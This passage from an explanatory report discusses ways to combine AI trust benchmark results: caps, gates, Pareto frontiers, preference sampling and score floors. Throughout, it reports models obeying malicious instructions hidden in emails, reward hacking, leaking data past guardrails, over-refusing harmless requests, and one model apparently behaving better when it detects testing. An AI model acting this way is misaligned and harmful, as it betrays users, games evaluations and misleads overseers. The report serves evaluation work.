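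To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if an agent scores 29.9 or less on security, on unnecessary steps or on reporting tool results faithfully. The agent with an average of 92 would get 30.

They tested five models on nine tasks and also classified each model's behaviour. "Safe by incompetence" means that the agent avoided harm only because it didn't understand the task:

| Model | Mean trust score | Safe and correct | Unsafe compliance | Safe by incompetence | Partial success |
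|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 22.6, mostly because it chose the wrong tools or used them incorrectly. Llama's main problem was also failing to do the work. Sarvam has a higher trust score than Llama, even though it more often carried out malicious instructions. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might do better with Llama, which would waste time but follow fewer malicious instructions.

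These results are preliminary because each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every record, including its own. Some of the labels are hard to reconcile with the scores. On a task with malicious instructions hidden in an email, Sonnet 5 scored 91 despite the label "unsafe compliance", while GPT-5 scored 30 with the label "safe by incompetence". On a harmless trip-planning task, both models got the unsafe label and scored at least 90. The cap is sensible, but it doesn't help if the component scores don't reflect the fault.

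### How a gate works

A gate is stricter than a cap because it sets the task's score to zero. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across simulated business applications, applies a gate to each of its 657 tasks. Every task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end.

Suppose a personnel department asks an agent to prepare for a new employee's first day. The four objectives are to create an email account, order a laptop, book a training session and notify the employee's manager. The guardrail is that nobody outside the department receives the employee's salary details. An agent that achieves three objectives scores 75%. If it also forwards the whole contract to the manager, it scores zero.

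Artificial Analysis publishes two results for each model. The score is the average over all tasks, with partial credit when the agent broke no guardrail. The share of tasks completed counts only those in which the agent achieved every objective and broke no guardrail. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis highlighted these models:

| | Score with partial credit | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
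| First | GPT-6 Astra (68.5%) | GPT-6 Astra (41.6%) |
| Second | Grok 4.6 (66.7%) | Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) |
| Third | GLM-5.3 (62.2%) | Claude Opus 5 (28.3%) |

Astra finished about 273 of the 657 tasks. It earned nearly 27 of its 68.5 points from partial credit on the other 384, averaging 46% on each. If the table shows the true top three on each measure, Grok finished at most 28.3% of the tasks, which puts it more than 13 points behind Astra on finished work, compared with less than two points on partial credit. The three models that finished the most tasks also took the top three places on the Intelligence Index that month, so here the stricter measure matched general capability more closely.

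Partial credit suits a company whose staff review and finish the agent's work. If nobody checks the work, a partly finished task may leave a new employee with an email account but no laptop, so the share of tasks completed in full is the better guide.

Both measures apply the gate, but neither shows how often a model broke a guardrail. An agent that does nothing scores zero on a task, and so does one that sends the salary details to the whole company. A buyer would need the violation rate as a separate figure.

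The gate also has much less effect on the Intelligence Index, where AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5%. Astra's 68.5% adds about 3.4 points to its index score, so it would have lost only those points if it had broken a guardrail in every task.

### Profiles and Pareto frontiers

A profile shows each property separately, so a high score on one can't offset a low score on another. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against uses such as terrorism and financial crime, pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless one and reports two scores. The risk score measures how readily a model produces harmful content, and the over-refusal score measures how often it refuses harmless requests. The leaderboard ranks models by risk and shows over-refusal in brackets, so readers can tell a careful model from one that refuses too much.

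Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a much longer profile, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8% of cases, followed by other OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had rates of 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

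Google's newer models led on a different property, resistance to hidden instructions. Attackers who hid instructions in material that a model was reading took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A programmer who gives an agent tests to pass would worry more about reward hacking, while a company whose agent answers public email would worry more about hidden instructions. An average of the two scores would give neither buyer a good measure of the risk that matters more to them.

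Even one column of a profile can be too broad. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that safety depended on the language, the evaluation method and whether models worked with text or images. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients would need safety results in Spanish.

A Pareto frontier can shorten a long profile without weights, so people who disagree about priorities can still agree on which models to remove. But it rarely leaves only one model. Models A and B from the earlier example are both on the frontier because each is better than the other on two properties. Adding properties usually leaves more models on the frontier, since almost any model is good at something.

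### Weights based on the user's losses

To choose between models on the frontier, a buyer needs weights, and the most defensible source is what each kind of failure costs. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 22 wrong answers in 100 and leaves 10 questions open, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 5 wrong answers and leaves 37 open. Suppose an open question costs $20 of a clerk's time. The cost of a wrong answer depends on whether somebody catches it:

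| Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.1, per 100 questions | Carbon, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (an editor always catches it) | $420 | $790 |
| $500 (it reaches a client) | $11,200 | $3,240 |

Carbon becomes the cheaper choice once a wrong answer costs a firm more than about one and a half times as much as an open question. A firm can use this result without knowing its losses precisely, as long as it can tell whether they are above or below that ratio, and most firms that advise clients probably can.

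This method doesn't work as well when losses are rare and enormous, because a small error in the estimated frequency can change the result. It also leaves out harm to people other than the buyer unless the buyer chooses to count it.

### Preference sampling

Many buyers can't state exact weights. They may know that privacy matters more than speed without knowing how much more. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, proposes trying a large number of possible weights and counting how often each model wins. Steinle works at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The method has five steps:

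1. Collect each model's scores on the chosen properties, on a common scale.
2. Give each property a number that reflects its importance.
3. Have a computer draw a random set of weights that add up to 100%, using those numbers as a guide.
4. Calculate every model's weighted average with these weights and record the winner.
5. Repeat the draw thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws that it won.

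The random weights come from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating weights that add up to 1, which takes one number for each property. A property's average weight is its number divided by the total. With [5, 3, 3], the first property gets 45% on average and the others 27% each. Larger numbers represent more confidence in these averages, so [50, 30, 30] has the same averages but the draws stay much closer to them. With [1, 1, 1], every possible combination of weights is equally likely.

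These are two possible draws for models A and B:

| Reasoning | Honesty | Reliability | Speed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 82.5 | 71 |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 64 | 83 |

If all four properties have the number 1, A wins 50.8% of draws in the long run and B wins 49.2%. The two are nearly tied, as they are on the plain average. If the buyer raises honesty to 3, which gives it half the weight on average, B wins 86%. A wins the other 14%, when honesty happens to get a low weight, so the score also shows how much the choice depends on the buyer's uncertainty.

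Steinle tried the method on published results from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. The Pareto frontier helped little, removing only one of the eight models in DecodingTrust and leaving 11 of the 21 in TrustLLM after Steinle averaged the detailed results. Preference sampling always produced a leader, as it must unless two models tie exactly.

The leader changed with the buyer's priorities. GPT-4 won in both collections when robustness mattered most, and Llama 2 won in both when privacy did. Even a small change in priorities could change the leader. In TrustLLM, GPT-4 led with 44.8% of draws when all six properties were set to 1. Llama 2 led with 44.0% when privacy was raised to 2, and with 99.3% when it was raised to 10. These models are too old to matter to a buyer now, but the tests show how the method behaves.

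Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise a frequent runner-up because it ignores the size of each win. On a plain average, Baidu's Ernie came second of the 21 models in TrustLLM, while Open-Assistant 12B came 17th. With equal numbers for every property, Ernie's preference score was 0.0% and Open-Assistant's was 9.8%. Ernie did well on most properties but was never the best on any of them. Open-Assistant did badly on most properties but had the best result for fairness. A buyer with unclear priorities might well prefer Ernie.

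Like mean win rates, the scores depend on which models are compared. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took wins from GPT-4 in DecodingTrust because the two had similar strengths. If so, a company that entered three versions of a model could find that they took wins from one another.

Steinle regards the Pareto frontier as a poor test of trustworthiness because about half the models on it never won in 100 million draws of the weights. But a model that can't win under any weights may still be the right choice. Suppose three models are scored on honesty and reliability. The first gets 90 and 10, the second 10 and 90, and the third 45 and 45. One of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 50, so the third never wins. Yet it is the only one without a very low score, and a buyer who needed at least 40 on both would have to choose it.

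### Floors and the choice between A and B

A buyer can express that kind of requirement as a floor, by setting a minimum for a property, removing every model below it, and comparing only the rest. Credo AI, which advises companies on AI governance, describes a similar procedure, in which a business deals with its "non-negotiables" first and then compares capability, safety, cost and speed. Keeping safety out of a reliability average, as the Princeton team did, has much the same purpose.

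A law firm choosing a model for legal research might set an honesty floor of 80 before looking at any results, because it doesn't want answers tailored to what its lawyers hope to hear. The firm rejects Model A, which scores 50 on honesty, and chooses Model B, which scores 90. It doesn't consider A's better reasoning and speed because A fell below the floor.

The same firm also wants a model to suggest names and slogans for a recruitment campaign. It sets no floor here, because staff will discard most of the suggestions. It weights reasoning at 50%, speed at 30%, and honesty and reliability at 10% each. A scores 85 and B scores 70, so the firm chooses A.

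| | Legal research | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty floor | 80 | None |
| Model A | Excluded | 85 |
| Model B | Chosen | 70 |
| Choice | B | A |

The two models tied at 75 on the plain average for both jobs. The firm gets a better result by using each model for the job it suits, which it would have been less likely to do if it had looked for one overall winner.

A high weight on honesty would also have favoured B in legal research, but it wouldn't offer the same protection as the floor. Suppose model D scores 98 for reasoning, 70 for honesty, 92 for reliability and 95 for speed. Even with half the weight on honesty and the rest divided equally, D beats B by 82.5 to 80. The floor excludes D whatever its other scores.

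The firm would need a second minimum score, for avoiding invented or irrelevant citations, since an honest model can sincerely cite a case that doesn't exist. If no model meets both minimums, the firm learns that none of the candidates is good enough for the job as planned, which an average could not show. It could then have a lawyer check every answer, or not use a model for this work.

### Setting and checking a floor

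Somebody has to choose the minimum score, and 80 is not obviously better than 75 or 90. A vendor has an interest in a minimum that its own product just meets, and a buyer who sets one after seeing the results can choose it to suit a preferred product. Costs provide a more objective basis for the choice. If each answer saves $30 of work and an unnoticed error costs $300, the model is worth using only if fewer than one answer in ten is wrong.

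Measurement error is a problem for models that score close to the floor. MASK scores can have margins of error of up to five points, so models with 79 and 81 may be equally honest, although a floor of 80 excludes only the first. A cautious buyer could require the lower end of a model's range to be above the floor. B would pass with 90 ± 5, but a model with 83 ± 5 would fail because its range extends down to 78.

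A gate's reliability depends on how faults are detected. In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis uses ordinary software, not a language model, to inspect the applications after the agent has finished. The software gives the same result every time, but it can find only the violations that someone has defined. Because it checks only at the end, an agent that deleted a file and then restored it would probably pass.

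Invented facts are harder to detect with simple rules, so the gate for legal tasks uses a language model as the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of true statements, and a single flag sets the score to zero, a flawless report containing 20 statements has an 18% chance of scoring zero. With an average, the report would lose only about 1% of its marks to these false alarms.

A published floor also gives developers a target. Raising a model's score from 78 to 81 would win customers who require at least 80, while raising another's from 81 to 95 might win none. fargento considers the more serious objection that a model trained to do well on an alignment benchmark may look safe when it isn't, whereas one trained to do well on a coding benchmark may be worse at coding than advertised. In reply, fargento says that companies already ask the public to trust private results, and outsiders can at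 least examine a public number.

That reply is reasonable, but outsiders need some questions the developer hasn't seen. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of its general index. These evaluations help less if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's audit found signs of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the best Risk Index score.

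Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that public comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety. They may, but such a race improves only what the tests measure, so evaluators will have to keep changing the tests.

### Trust scores that go out of date

The successor to a model that passes a floor may fail it. *The Moving Target*, a 2026 audit, compared three successive generations of four families of open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used five trust-related benchmarks and three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by clearly more than chance would explain, even when the researchers left out any one benchmark or family.

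The main result shows that a score for one version is poor evidence about the next. It doesn't show that newer models are less trustworthy, because it includes changes in both directions. The audit didn't cover closed services or larger models, which many hospitals and law firms use. Customers of a closed service arguably face a greater risk, since the company can change the model without changing its name. *The Moving Target* recommends labeling every trust score with a date and an exact version, and testing again after each important release.

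Tests can also become outdated. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning that leading models score too well for it to distinguish between them. A buyer who required a minimum XSTest score would therefore exclude almost none of them.
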